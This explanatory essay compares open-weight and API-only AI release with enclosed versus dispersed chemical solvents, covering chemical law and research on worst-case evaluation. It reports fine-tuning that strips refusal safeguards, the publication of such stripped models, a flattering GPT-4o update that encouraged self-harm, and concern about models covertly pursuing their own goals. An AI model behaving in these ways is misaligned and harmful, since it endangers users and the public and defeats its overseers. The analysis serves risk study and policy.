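# Open-Weight and API-Only AI Release Compared with Dispersed and Enclosed Chemicals

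## The solvent argument and the two ways to release an AI model

AI developers release their models in two main ways. Some publish the model's files for anyone to download and run. Others keep the files on their own servers and sell access, so users can send questions and receive answers but never get a copy of the model. A developer can monitor, correct or withdraw a model on its own servers, but it has much less control over copies on other people's machines.

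Chemists face a similar distinction with solvents, the liquids that dissolve the other ingredients of a product or reaction. A solvent may stay inside a factory's pipes or go down the drains of several million kitchens. Green chemistry, which designs products and processes to use and create fewer hazardous substances, took shape in the 1990s. Chemists in the field came to hold that the better of two solvents for use in a factory may not be the better one for use in a kitchen.

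Most writing on AI release distinguishes published models from hosted ones without mentioning chemistry. Sources support the chemical half of the comparison, but extending the argument from solvents to AI models is an inference that could fail at several points.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Methanol, an alcohol used in windscreen-washer fluid and other car products, can blind or kill someone who drinks it. That capacity for harm is its hazard, and it is the same in a locked steel tank as in an unlabelled bottle under the sink. Exposure is how much contact people or the environment have with the methanol. Risk is the expected harm, which depends on both hazard and exposure. *Principles of Green Chemistry*, a Penn State course page, gives the relation as risk = f(hazard, exposure).

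The same page describes an accident involving methanol at Warsaw Chemical Co., which makes car-washing products in Warsaw, Indiana. The company kept its chemicals, mostly methanol, in monitored tanks with a second layer of containment, had technicians check the equipment regularly and trained staff to deal with leaks. The finished product held only small amounts of anything hazardous. All of this limited exposure but did not reduce the hazard itself. Then a fire set off several explosions, the tanks ruptured, and the chemicals escaped, possibly through a storm drain into a nearby lake. The response again aimed to limit exposure, through an evacuation, a ban on using the lake and a clean-up of the soil.

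Penn State therefore favors reducing hazard over controlling exposure, as green chemistry usually does. A harmless material stays harmless if the tank bursts. Exposure controls also become less effective further along the chain from factory to user, because people there know less about what they are handling. According to the page, though, a company needs expertise and money to find a substitute and has to stay in business while it looks.

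That preference has limits, because the least hazardous solvent is not always the best one. If it were, water would be the best choice in almost every case.

### Why no solvent is green for every use

Philip Jessop, a chemist at Queen's University in Kingston, Canada, explained why a solvent can be green in one application but not in another in "Green/Alternative Solvents", a 2017 chapter in the *Encyclopedia of Sustainable Technologies*. In an enclosed process, the plant can collect and reuse the solvent, so the energy use and pollution from recycling count towards its environmental impact and may determine which solvent is greenest. A solvent in a consumer product will probably escape into the environment during use rather than be recycled, so its own effect on the environment matters more than the impact of recycling. Jessop therefore defines a green solvent as the one that gives a product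 or process "the least environmental impact over its entire life cycle".

His example is water, which is a very green solvent in toilet-bowl cleaner but not in the manufacture of the non-stick polymer PTFE (Teflon). Making PTFE in water requires perfluorinated surfactants, soap-like additives that persist in the environment. Supercritical carbon dioxide, which is hot and compressed enough to behave partly like a gas and partly like a liquid, works well without any surfactant and seems to be the greenest choice for making PTFE.

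The PTFE case supports the general claim better than it supports the point about recycling. Water compares poorly there because of what has to be added to it, and the energy needed to recover it matters little. *The green solvent*, a critical review of the concept by Winterton (2021), gives better evidence on recovery. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes 2,257 kilojoules, while evaporating a kilogram of toluene, a common and far more toxic solvent, takes 413. A factory that purifies its solvent by evaporation therefore uses much more energy if the solvent is water. It may also have to treat waste water very extensively before discharging any into a river. Winterton remarks that laboratory chemists tend not to notice this because they take electricity and cooling water for granted.

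Water sometimes works well as a solvent inside a plant, and the main exception fits Jessop's reasoning. One industrial process turns propene into aldehydes in water, on a scale of 600,000 tonnes a year. The products do not dissolve in water, so the plant can separate them easily and the usual objection to water does not apply.

Winterton judges, however, that the scattered use of household products makes them "very difficult, if not impossible, to contain or recover", so that manufacturers have to change the solvent or use less of it. For example, no one can recapture what evaporates from a drying wall, but paint makers cut their emissions of volatile organic compounds by replacing organic solvents with water.

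The manufacturers reason in the same way. In *Opportunities for greener alternatives in chemical formulations*, Jessop, Ahmadpour and colleagues (2015) listed, on behalf of an industry roundtable of 13 companies, the ten classes of ingredient in household and personal-care products that most need replacing. They gave the way these ingredients are used as the reason, because many end up in the sewers or go straight into the environment.

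Dispersal also comes in degrees, and the paper's account of recommendations from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shows how much a degree can matter. Take an ingredient that harms aquatic life at 5 parts per million. The EPA's recommendations allow it in an ordinary product that drains to a sewer, provided that it breaks down fast enough and does not build up in living things. They rule it out of a product that people release directly into the environment, however fast it breaks down. The ingredient and its hazard are identical in both cases. What differs is a sewage system standing between the user and the river, which presumably works as a partial enclosure. (Chemical law proper has its own ways of sorting uses, which the next section takes up.)

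Ionic liquids show how chemists can misjudge a solvent by looking at only part of the evidence. These are salts that melt below 100 °C, some of them below room temperature. They hardly evaporate, so they do not escape into the air as ordinary solvents do, and after 1998 many chemists described them as green. But this also means that a plant cannot purify them by distillation, and Winterton lists the difficulty of recovering them among the reasons why industry has not adopted them widely. Jessop (2017), in *Fundamental properties and practical applications of ionic liquids*, also called the early claims overstated because making the liquids does more damage than the liquids themselves. He concluded that only a life-cycle assessment for a particular application can settle whether an ionic liquid is green. Clarke, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Green and Sustainable Solvents in Chemical Processes*,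 wrote more generally that how a substance is deployed matters as much to sustainability as what it is made from.

Jessop does not claim that enclosure removes a hazard. The methanol in the Warsaw tanks was as poisonous as any other methanol. Enclosure makes other burdens more prominent: the energy used in recovery, the treatment of waste, and the additives. The same limits apply when the argument is extended to AI. Putting a model behind an interface does not reduce its score to zero, and the total must include the burdens of running the interface.

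### The argument in numbers

A small calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose two solvents do the same job equally well. Solvent A is nasty but cheap to recover, and solvent B is mild but expensive to recover, rather like toluene and water. For each tonne that passes through the process:

impact = (loss share × hazard) + (recovered share × recovery cost)

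| | Hazard | Recovery cost | Impact at 2% loss | Impact at 100% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent A | 10 | 1 | 1.18 | 10 |
| Solvent B | 1 | 3 | 2.96 | 1 |

If L is the share of solvent lost, A scores 10L + (1 − L), or 1 + 9L, and B scores 3 − 2L. A lower score is better. At 2% loss, which represents a well-run plant, A scores 1.18 and B scores 2.96. At 100% loss, which represents a consumer product, no solvent is recovered, so A scores 10 and B scores 1. The scores are equal when 11L = 2, so the ranking flips at a loss of about 18%.

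Winterton reports that Europe's solvents industry uses about 5 million tons a year and that European inventories record 2 to 3 million tons of volatile organic compounds emitted annually between 2008 and 2018. The two figures may not cover exactly the same substances, but they suggest that roughly half of all solvent escapes. That average combines uses as different as sealed reactors and drying paint, so a single ranking of solvents for all uses would be of little help.

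The flip point depends heavily on the hazard. If A's hazard rises from 10 to 100 and nothing else changes, A scores 2.98 at 2% loss and B scores 2.96. The milder solvent is then slightly better even in the well-run plant, because a severe enough hazard outweighs a small leak. An average can also hide how the loss occurs. A plant that loses 2% of every tonne has the same long-run loss share as one that loses nothing for forty-nine years and everything in the fiftieth, but only the steady loss gives managers any warning.

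The formula can also be used to choose the setting for a given solvent, rather than the solvent for a given setting, and this may be the more useful question for AI. On these assumptions, a substance is worth enclosing when its hazard is greater than the cost of recovering it. A has a hazard of 10 per tonne and a recovery cost of 1, so it is worth enclosing. B has a hazard of only 1 per tonne and a recovery cost of 3, so it is more sensible to let it go, as people do with the water in toilet cleaner.

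The formula leaves out the impact of manufacture, which Jessop's definition includes and which turned out to matter a great deal for ionic liquids. A plant that recovers most of its solvent buys only enough to replace what it loses, so the impact of making that replacement solvent would be added to the hazard figure. The omission makes little difference to a choice between two ways of releasing one finished model, because the developer has already trained it.

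### Weights, interfaces and safeguards

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a large collection of numbers, usually billions, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces better output. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model or alter it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023. Such a model is not necessarily open source, because its developer may withhold the training data and code. An API-only model is one that people use through an interface run by a provider, who keeps the weights. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests. For this comparison, a chat website works in much the same way. OpenAI sold API access to GPT-4 in 2023.

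Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour or skills. It normally takes far less data and computing power than the original training, which is much of the appeal of open weights. Without asking the developer, a hospital can fine-tune a general model to summarise its own patient notes without sending them outside the building, and somebody else can fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some providers also sell fine-tuning through their interfaces, but they can inspect the training examples and refuse a customer.

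Safeguards are measures against harmful use, and their location matters because only some come with a model's weights. Developers build some safeguards into the model, chiefly by training it to refuse certain requests. People who have the weights also get these safeguards, but may be able to train them away. Other safeguards operate around the model, including filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of customer behavior, and account bans. These stay with the provider, and people who download the weights may or may not set up their own filters.

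### From solvents to models

The table below uses these terms to apply the solvent formula to AI release. Each row is an inference from the analogy, and none of the chemists above proposed it.

| Solvent | AI model |
|---|---|
| Loss share | Share of use outside the developer's control |
| Recovery, and its cost | Monitoring, correction and withdrawal, and their cost |
| The solvent's own hazard | What the model can do once someone has altered it |

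An open-weight release has a loss share close to 100%, even if nearly everyone who downloads the model is harmless, because the developer has no control over how downloaded copies are used. An API-only release has a lower loss share, but not zero, because monitoring will miss some harmful requests and someone may steal the weights. Theft is more like a burst tank than a steady leak, since it releases the whole model at once.

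The analogy is weaker here because the damage from escaped solvent grows roughly with the amount, while the effects of a model vary widely from one use to another. Most uses do no harm and many do good, but a handful might do a great deal of damage. The amount of use that escapes control is therefore of little value alone as a measure of exposure, which also has to cover who the users are, what they can do with the model and for how long.

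People who borrow the solvent argument are most likely to forget the recovery row. A provider that wants to catch misuse has to pay staff, run filters and look at what its customers type. It will also turn away some people with good reasons for asking. The size of these burdens is a question for later, but they correspond to the 2,257 kilojoules per kilogram, and leaving them out would bias the comparison towards API-only release.

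The hazard row covers the model as someone might alter it, because the people whom safeguards are meant to stop have a reason to remove them. A chemist assessing drain cleaner looks at the liquid as well as the child-proof cap, and trained refusals in a downloadable model are arguably closer to the cap than to the liquid. Jessop pointed out that a standard biodegradability test can pass an ionic liquid that contains a core highly resistant to breaking down. A developer who tests only whether the model refuses as shipped could make a similar mistake.

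For both chemicals and AI models, the property that makes something hazardous is sometimes the one that makes it useful. Preservatives keep bacteria and fungi out of shampoo by killing them, and Jessop and colleagues note that they are often similarly toxic to water fleas. The companies wanted gentler preservatives that still worked, but they had few to choose from and warned that leaving products less protected has its own risks. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful both to an engineer who fixes them and to an attacker who exploits them first. So a developer cannot assume that a milder model will do the same job, even though the milder solvent, B, did in the calculation.

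Whether an interface is better than open weights depends on the model. If a model could do little harm even after hostile fine-tuning, it would be like solvent B, and enclosing it would cost more than it saved. If the altered model could do serious harm, enclosure is better under the formula, provided that the enclosure holds and costs less to run than the harm it prevents. A model with an extreme hazard may be too dangerous to release even through a slightly leaky interface, just as solvent A became unfit for a slightly leaky enclosure when its hazard rose to 100.

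All of this assumes that the two ways of releasing a model match the two settings in chemistry, with open weights corresponding to the toilet cleaner and the API to the sealed plant. But a bank can download open weights and run them on locked servers under closer watch than a factory, and an API that answers millions of strangers is not much like a sealed plant. It is therefore unclear whether weights behave like a dispersed product or an enclosed process.

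## How chemical law treats enclosed and dispersed uses, and where model weights differ

Regulators have spent about fifty years deciding what counts as enclosed, and their rules help with difficult cases, such as a bank that runs downloaded weights on locked servers. The European Union's main chemicals law is REACH, formally *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year must generally register it and supply data on its hazards. They can supply much less data if the substance never leaves the pipework.

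### Lighter duties inside the plant

The lighter duties cover intermediates, which are substances that a factory uses up in making other substances. One is 1,2-dichloroethane, a carcinogen that manufacturers turn into vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic. A company that makes and uses an intermediate on one site can register it with the data it already has, without running new tests. It also pays a lower fee, and the authorities do not put its registration through their usual evaluation.

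In return, the company must keep the substance under "strictly controlled conditions". Equipment must contain the substance throughout its life cycle, including during cleaning, sampling, storage and waste disposal. Only trained and authorised staff may handle it, and they must purge or wash the system before opening it. A company that cannot meet these conditions has to register in full.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) interprets this strictly. According to ECHA's *How to assess whether a substance is used as an intermediate* (2014), masks and gloves cannot make up for poor containment in normal operation. The company must also minimise emissions, even if they are already below a level thought to be safe. The guide describes pressure gauges and leak sensors wired to control-room alarms, and ECHA expects staff to investigate the cause of every alarm.

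A supplier can also ship an intermediate to another company. The supplier must confirm that the customer uses it under the same conditions, or get the customer to confirm this. It must also keep a list of customers to show the authorities. This is weaker than inspection, since the supplier may rely only on the customer's statement.

The bank's own use of the weights could well be enclosed, but the developer who published them cannot confirm how everyone else uses them and usually has no list of those users. These rules therefore suggest that publication counts as dispersed use, even if some recipients are careful. A developer who licensed the weights only to ten vetted banks would be closer to the supplier of a transported intermediate.

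An API-only model resembles an intermediate used on site, because the weights stay on the provider's servers and only the answers leave. The match is imperfect because a factory can test its finished product for leftover intermediate and remove it, whereas a provider that contains the weights perfectly can still give somebody harmful instructions.

### The ban on supplying the public

Exposure matters much less under REACH once a substance is on sale to the public. Entries 28 to 30 of ECHA's *Annex XVII to REACH* cover substances that regulators have classified and listed as known or presumed causes of cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm. Nobody may supply them to the general public, alone or in a mixture, at or above a set concentration. The usual limit is 0.1% for carcinogens and mutagens and 0.3% for reproductive toxicants. Packages sold to businesses must carry the words "Restricted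 to professional users".

A substance's hazard classification is enough to keep it out of products sold to the public. The authorities do not have to show that any particular paint or glue would expose a customer to a harmful dose. 1,2-dichloroethane is on the list, so European law bars hardware shops from selling it but allows its use by the tonne in sealed reactors.

The ban exempts medicines and cosmetics, which have their own laws. It also exempts artists' paints and motor fuels, although petrol contains benzene, a carcinogen. Fuels sold in closed systems, such as bottles of liquid gas, are exempt too. A substance can therefore be in millions of homes and still be partly enclosed, if its container keeps the substance from escaping.

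### How much regulators assume will escape

For uses that the law permits, a company may have to estimate how much of a substance will reach the environment. ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2016) gives default release factors for companies that have no better figures:

| Use | Released to air | Released to water, before sewage treatment |
|---|---|---|
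| Intermediate in a factory | 5% | 2% |
| Solvent or similar processing aid in a factory | 100% | 100% |
| Solvent or similar processing aid in widespread indoor use, such as in household cleaners | 100% | 100% |

The columns are separate worst cases, so they can add up to more than 100%. The defaults do not account for a substance's tendency to evaporate or dissolve. These factors date from version 3.0 of the guidance. The agency has since updated its exposure models, and SpecialChem's *ECHA launches new platform for REACH and biocides risk assessments* reports that the latest scientific updates are available only in the agency's new Chesar Platform, though the agency still supports the older tool for now.

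The first and last rows fit the solvent argument, since they fall on opposite sides of the loss share at which the two invented solvents switched order. The middle row seems to be an exception, because it shows a high loss for a factory, which is supposed to be the enclosed setting. ECHA explains that the defaults assume no risk management. A solvent aids a process without being used up, so all of it will eventually escape unless it is captured. A factory can claim a lower figure only if it identifies the equipment that captures the solvent and shows how well that equipment works.

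The same presumption would be sensible for AI. A provider would get credit only for filters, monitoring and security that it could show to be effective, not for simply having an interface. This is an inference from the chemical rules, and no AI law described here works this way.

### PCBs and trust in enclosure

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are a difficult case for relying on enclosure. These oily liquids insulate well and barely burn, so from around 1930 manufacturers put them in electrical equipment such as transformers and capacitors. Manufacturers also used PCBs in paints, sealants and carbonless copying paper. In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported finding PCBs in wildlife. The stability that made them useful in transformers also kept them from breaking down in the environment, and they built up in animal fat.

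A 1968 leak showed early on that closed systems can also cause harm. PCB fluid escaped from the heating pipes of a rice-oil factory in western Japan, and well over a thousand people who ate the oil fell ill.

In February 1973 the council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, told members to end most uses of PCBs. It still allowed a few, chiefly in electrical equipment and in heat-transfer systems outside food and drug plants. The reasoning was close to Jessop's. PCBs could not be recovered from paint, but a transformer held them in a steel case and had an owner and a fixed location.

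The United States wrote a similar idea into the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. From 1978 the Act barred people from making, selling or using PCBs except in a "totally enclosed manner", which it defined as one that keeps any exposure of people or the environment insignificant. The EPA could authorise other uses if they posed no unreasonable risk. From 1979 the Act also banned the manufacture of PCBs, again allowing exemptions.

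The EPA then had to decide which uses were totally enclosed. Its 1979 rules included intact, non-leaking transformers and capacitors, so most of the PCBs still in service could stay there without further controls. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington found that the EPA lacked substantial evidence that exposure from this equipment was insignificant. The EPA's classification depended largely on the equipment not leaking, but a transformer that is sound when inspected may leak years later.

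Removing all this equipment at once would have endangered the electricity supply, so the court let it stay in service while the EPA gathered evidence. In 1982 the agency authorised most of the equipment under the unreasonable-risk test instead. It required regular inspections for leaks and set earlier deadlines for removing equipment near food and animal feed.

By then the case for inspections was stronger. In February 1981, about three months after the ruling, an electrical fire started in the basement of a state office building in Binghamton, New York. A transformer cracked, and soot containing PCBs, dioxins and furans spread through all 18 floors. The building stayed shut for 13 years. Slower leaks also continued. The EPA has warned schools that fluorescent light fittings made before 1979 may contain PCBs in small capacitors, which are now well past their design life and can drip or catch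 fire. Under the Stockholm Convention of 2001, countries were meant to take the remaining PCB equipment out of use by 2025, more than fifty years after the OECD's decision.

Much of the PCB contamination in the environment came from paints, sealants and other open uses, and there would presumably be more if those uses had continued. Closed uses delayed the release of PCBs, but the containers wore out before the PCBs broke down, and many of the containers' later owners did not know what was inside.

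A more recent American case also concerned what happens at the end of a product's life. DecaBDE is a flame retardant used in plastics and textiles. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that a federal appeals court sent back the EPA's rule on decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated. These routes were waste disposal, wastewater treatment and biosolids (treated sewage sludge), according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*.

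An API-only model poses the equivalent problem after it is retired. Its weights are as capable on an old backup drive as they were in service, and a bankrupt company may not guard its drives well. A claim that a model is enclosed ought to cover the years after the provider stops selling access.

### Methylene chloride and the opposite mistake

American courts faced the reverse problem with methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers and industrial cleaners. The EPA finished an evaluation of 53 uses in June 2020 and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them, according to Bergeson (2026), *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*.

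The rule that followed in May 2024 separated the uses much as a green chemist might. It banned 40 and let 13 commercial or industrial uses continue under strict controls. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) gives the new workplace limits as 2 parts per million averaged over eight hours and 16 over fifteen minutes. The older federal limits were 25 and 125.

None of this is now in force. On 15 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down the rule, together with the finding of risk behind it, and sent both back to the EPA. Many laboratories had barely begun to comply: AIHA's *EPA Extends Compliance Deadlines for Methylene Chloride Final Rule* (2025) records that the EPA had given those outside the federal government until 9 November 2026 to carry out their first monitoring. (An EPA ban from 2019 on methylene chloride in consumer paint strippers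 was a separate rule.)

The court objected that the EPA had judged the chemical as a whole, when the law required it to judge each use. It also found no substantial evidence for the agency's assumption that workers wore no protective equipment. Before the ruling, in May 2025, the EPA had told the court that it would not defend two of its earlier positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

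In 1980 a court faulted the EPA for assuming without enough evidence that enclosure worked, and in 2026 another court faulted it for assuming, also without enough evidence, that protection was missing. The rulings are compatible because both required evidence about the actual conditions of use, and neither treated the chemical's hazard as enough to settle the matter.

European and American law differ more on who has to produce that evidence. A European factory that wants lighter duties has to show that it contains the substance. After the Fifth Circuit's ruling, an American agency that wants to restrict a use has to show that the existing protection is inadequate. Outsiders know little about how well an AI provider's monitoring works, so who bears the burden of proof could decide many AI cases.

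### Should hazard alone decide?

Industry has long complained that hazard-based rules ban useful substances along with dangerous ones, since almost anything is harmful in some dose or setting. If Europe applied its public-supply ban inside factories, manufacturers would lose 1,2-dichloroethane and with it the main route to PVC, though hardly anyone outside the plants is exposed to it. The Fifth Circuit accepted a legal version of this complaint. TSCA allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary" to remove an unreasonable risk, so the EPA could not ban nearly all uses of a hazardous chemical without showing that each use required a ban.

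Defenders of hazard-based rules can answer that REACH applies them only where exposure is hard to control, and makes exceptions for products that people would badly miss. They can also point to the delays of risk-based regulation, since no methylene chloride rule is in place more than six years after the EPA finished evaluating the solvent. In *Court’s methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, written for the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, Hitchcock (2026) argues that the ruling endangers workers and the public because the solvent can kill and is linked to cancer and brain damage.

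According to ECHA, nobody can reliably predict long-term exposure to substances that persist in the environment and accumulate in living things, such as PCBs. A company therefore cannot calculate a safe level of release and has to minimise emissions instead. Assessments of these substances focus mainly on hazard, more because there is no usable exposure figure than out of caution.

The reply is persuasive for dispersed uses and weak for enclosed ones, which is roughly where REACH draws the line. Applied to AI, it would support judging open-weight models mainly by hazard, without implying anything so strict for API-only models. But regulators can exempt artists' paints because those paints have a specific use, whereas a developer cannot release the weights of a general-purpose model for translation and coding only. A ban on the model's dangerous uses would therefore prevent its other uses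 too, so judging by hazard alone is likely to sacrifice more benefits for models than for solvents.

### Copies do not dilute

Some AI researchers have already looked to chemical regulation for guidance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviews several safety-critical industries and places novel chemicals among those most like AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. The paper is about companies' internal use of the advanced models they build, so it does not compare open weights with APIs. For that comparison, the differences between weights and chemicals matter more than the similarities.

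Chemicals usually become less concentrated as they spread. ECHA's standard calculation assumes that a sewage works discharges 2,000 cubic metres of treated water a day into a river carrying 18,000, which dilutes any residue tenfold. The default dilution for the sea is a hundredfold. The company then divides the predicted concentration by the highest concentration expected to do no harm, and a ratio below 1 means the risk is under control. Suppose the treated water contains 50 micrograms of a solvent per litre and the safe level is 2. The discharge would fail the test in the river, with 5 micrograms per litre and a ratio of 2.5, but pass in the sea, with 0.5 micrograms per litre and a ratio of 0.25.

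Nothing similar happens to model weights, because the millionth copy is exactly as capable as the first and making it uses up none of the original. A ban on manufacture could cap the amount of PCBs, but a developer who stops distributing a model does not stop other people from copying it. This strengthens the case for judging weights by hazard, because developers cannot count on wide distribution to reduce the danger to a safe level.

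Persistent pollutants are a better comparison than ordinary solvents, but still an imperfect one. A copy of a large model does nothing until somebody runs it on expensive hardware, so far fewer people may be able to use the model than can download it. Exposure therefore still matters to some extent.

### Misuse needs a user

A solvent in a river poisons fish regardless of anyone's intent, but most of the harms that people fear from published weights require someone who intends them, and often some skill as well. As an invented example, suppose a million people download a model, one in 100,000 of them wants to do serious damage, and one in ten of those has the skill to succeed. The model then has one dangerous user. A hazard assessment covers only what that person could do and leaves out the other 999,999, so the need for intent weakens the case for relying on such an assessment.

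This difference weakens the comparison less than the arithmetic suggests. Pollution spreads without intent, whereas a person who wants to cause harm looks for the most useful tool, and publishing a model's weights ensures that they can get it.

Chemical law has separate rules for deliberate misuse, and these may be a better analogy for AI release than the rules on solvents. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. EU rules on explosives precursors limit the concentration of hydrogen peroxide that the public can buy and require sellers to report suspicious purchases. These rules select chemicals by hazard, then restrict access based on the buyer's identity and purpose. An API provider can run similar checks on its customers, but someone who posts weights for anonymous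 download cannot check who is downloading them or why.

Some possible harms from AI need no malicious user. Stix and colleagues are concerned with models that covertly pursue their own goals while doing research inside an AI company. If a model can behave that way, it more closely resembles a leaking solvent, and its hazard should count for more.

### Defenders get copies too

A solvent is usually no longer useful once it has escaped, but a published model remains useful to the people who have it, including those who protect others. A hospital's security team can run it on confidential systems to look for weaknesses, and academics can study its inner workings without a company's permission. Some of what they learn will reduce the harm that other people could do with the same model.

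Judging model weights by hazard alone counts what attackers gain but leaves out what defenders gain. How much this omission matters depends on the kind of harm. Software defenders can use a model to find a flaw, write a patch and send it to millions of machines, although many owners will be slow to install it. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, defenders might need months to develop and distribute a vaccine, even if they used the same model. The benefit to defenders is therefore a reason to assess different dangers separately, not a general argument for publishing weights.

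### Users can make a model more dangerous

Customers seldom make a solvent more toxic after buying it, but people who download a model can fine-tune it on specialist material, connect it to other software or train away its refusals. The versions in circulation a year later may therefore be more hazardous than the one the developer released.

Chemical regulators have faced a milder form of this problem. Substances can change during use or in the environment, and ECHA tells companies to assess the resulting products if they are stable or toxic. After the Binghamton fire, for example, the soot contained furans, some of them more toxic than the PCBs they had formed from. An assessment of only the liquid in the transformer would not have covered them.

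Because users can strengthen a model, there is a better case for judging its weights by hazard, provided the assessment covers altered versions. But the hazard is also harder to measure. Chemists can often predict from a substance's structure what it will break down into, and then test those products. AI developers can test the modifications they know about at release, but the weights will still be available when someone finds a more effective one.

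## The view that released weights should be judged by their worst modified form

AI developers usually test a model in the form they will release. But people who want to misuse an open-weight model will choose whichever altered version helps them most. Under the strictest of the main views on AI release, developers should therefore judge open weights by the most dangerous version anyone could realistically make from them.

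To apply this view, testers use worst-case evaluation. They remove a model's safeguards, strengthen its dangerous skills, and then measure what it can do.

Many people who hold this view also value open models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, helped write one of the fullest versions of the argument.

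### Safeguards that stay behind

People who download a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters and monitoring. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on protections that users cannot switch off so easily. Casper and O'Brien's co-authors include researchers at AISI and at Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models.

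They found little that lasts. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard trained into a model, so a developer can only hope to make the job burdensome. Inventors of tamper-resistant training often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. In tests by other researchers, the best defences have held for only several hundred training steps. Casper and colleagues add that even a defence that held for thousands of steps might cost an attacker a few minutes and tens of dollars. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) proposes a newer defence and reports that it slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. (Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a different kind of defence, since it gives an attacker less to uncover.)

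The developer also cannot take back a model once its weights are released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues were writing. OpenAI has no comparable way to withdraw those copies. According to AISI, a developer who releases weights gives up such options permanently.

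The safeguards also need to be removed only once. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people without those skills can then download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

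*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a model may pass its evaluation even though versions derived from it would fail, and nobody has to test those versions before using them. Some will be unsafe by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. A hospital that adapts a model to its patient notes, for example, could make it less safe without noticing.

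### What tests of the shipped model miss

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI measured how far a test of the shipped version can mislead. They tested Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, which ranged from half a billion to 405 billion weights. They recorded how often each model complied with dangerous requests and how accurately it answered a multiple-choice exam on related knowledge, then multiplied the two to get a score for "effective dangerous capability". The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores with and without its safeguards.

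Most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests as shipped and with up to 95% once the researchers had removed the safeguards. Accuracy on the exam hardly changed, so refusal training had hidden the models' knowledge without removing it. Accuracy depended on model size, rising from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

Simple arithmetic shows why the gap grows. Suppose every shipped model complies with 5% of requests and every stripped one with 95%. Removing the safeguards then raises the smallest model's score from 0.03 to 0.52 and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The measured scores followed the same pattern in both families. A developer who tested only the shipped versions would have found the largest model hardly more dangerous than the smallest.

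The score is a rough measure. The exam questions are harmless in themselves, random guessing would get a quarter of them right, and a model that passes may still be a poor guide to laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the exam. They also tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. But a better exam would be unlikely to change the finding about refusals. Removing safeguards also does not necessarily reduce the quality of a model's answers. One method made answers to ordinary trivia questions noticeably worse, while another had almost no effect.

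### Four dimensions and a lower threshold

Many AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill that trigger stronger precautions. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should cross such a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They reach this conclusion by considering four dimensions of risk:

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when weights are public |
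|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight | Use spreads to places the developer cannot see |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker can get a copy |
| Enabling capability | The skills that make a particular harm possible | The relevant skills are those a well-resourced user could draw out by fine-tuning |
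| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders can get and adapt a copy too |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and societal resilience determines how much risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount. The same weights could therefore be acceptable in a country where DNA suppliers screen their orders but not in one where they don't, although in practice a developer cannot publish weights for only one country.

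The provider of a hosted model can turn away some attackers and respond to those it catches. Nobody can do this for a published model, so even if the two are equally capable as shipped, a larger share of attempts to misuse the published one will go ahead, and some will use a strengthened version. A published model therefore becomes unacceptably risky at a lower shipped capability than a hosted one.

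Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four dimensions together rather than testing each separately, so two careful assessors could disagree about how much lower the threshold should be. A developer must also avoid counting the same danger twice. If its testers measured a strengthened model, the result already includes what an attacker could add, so any further reduction in the threshold should cover only the lost controls and whatever the testers missed.

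The difference between open-weight and hosted models is also less clear-cut than the table shows. Tse and colleagues concede that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models. They base their case for a lower threshold on misuse and accidents, and leave out the danger of AI systems escaping human control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

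### The argument in numbers

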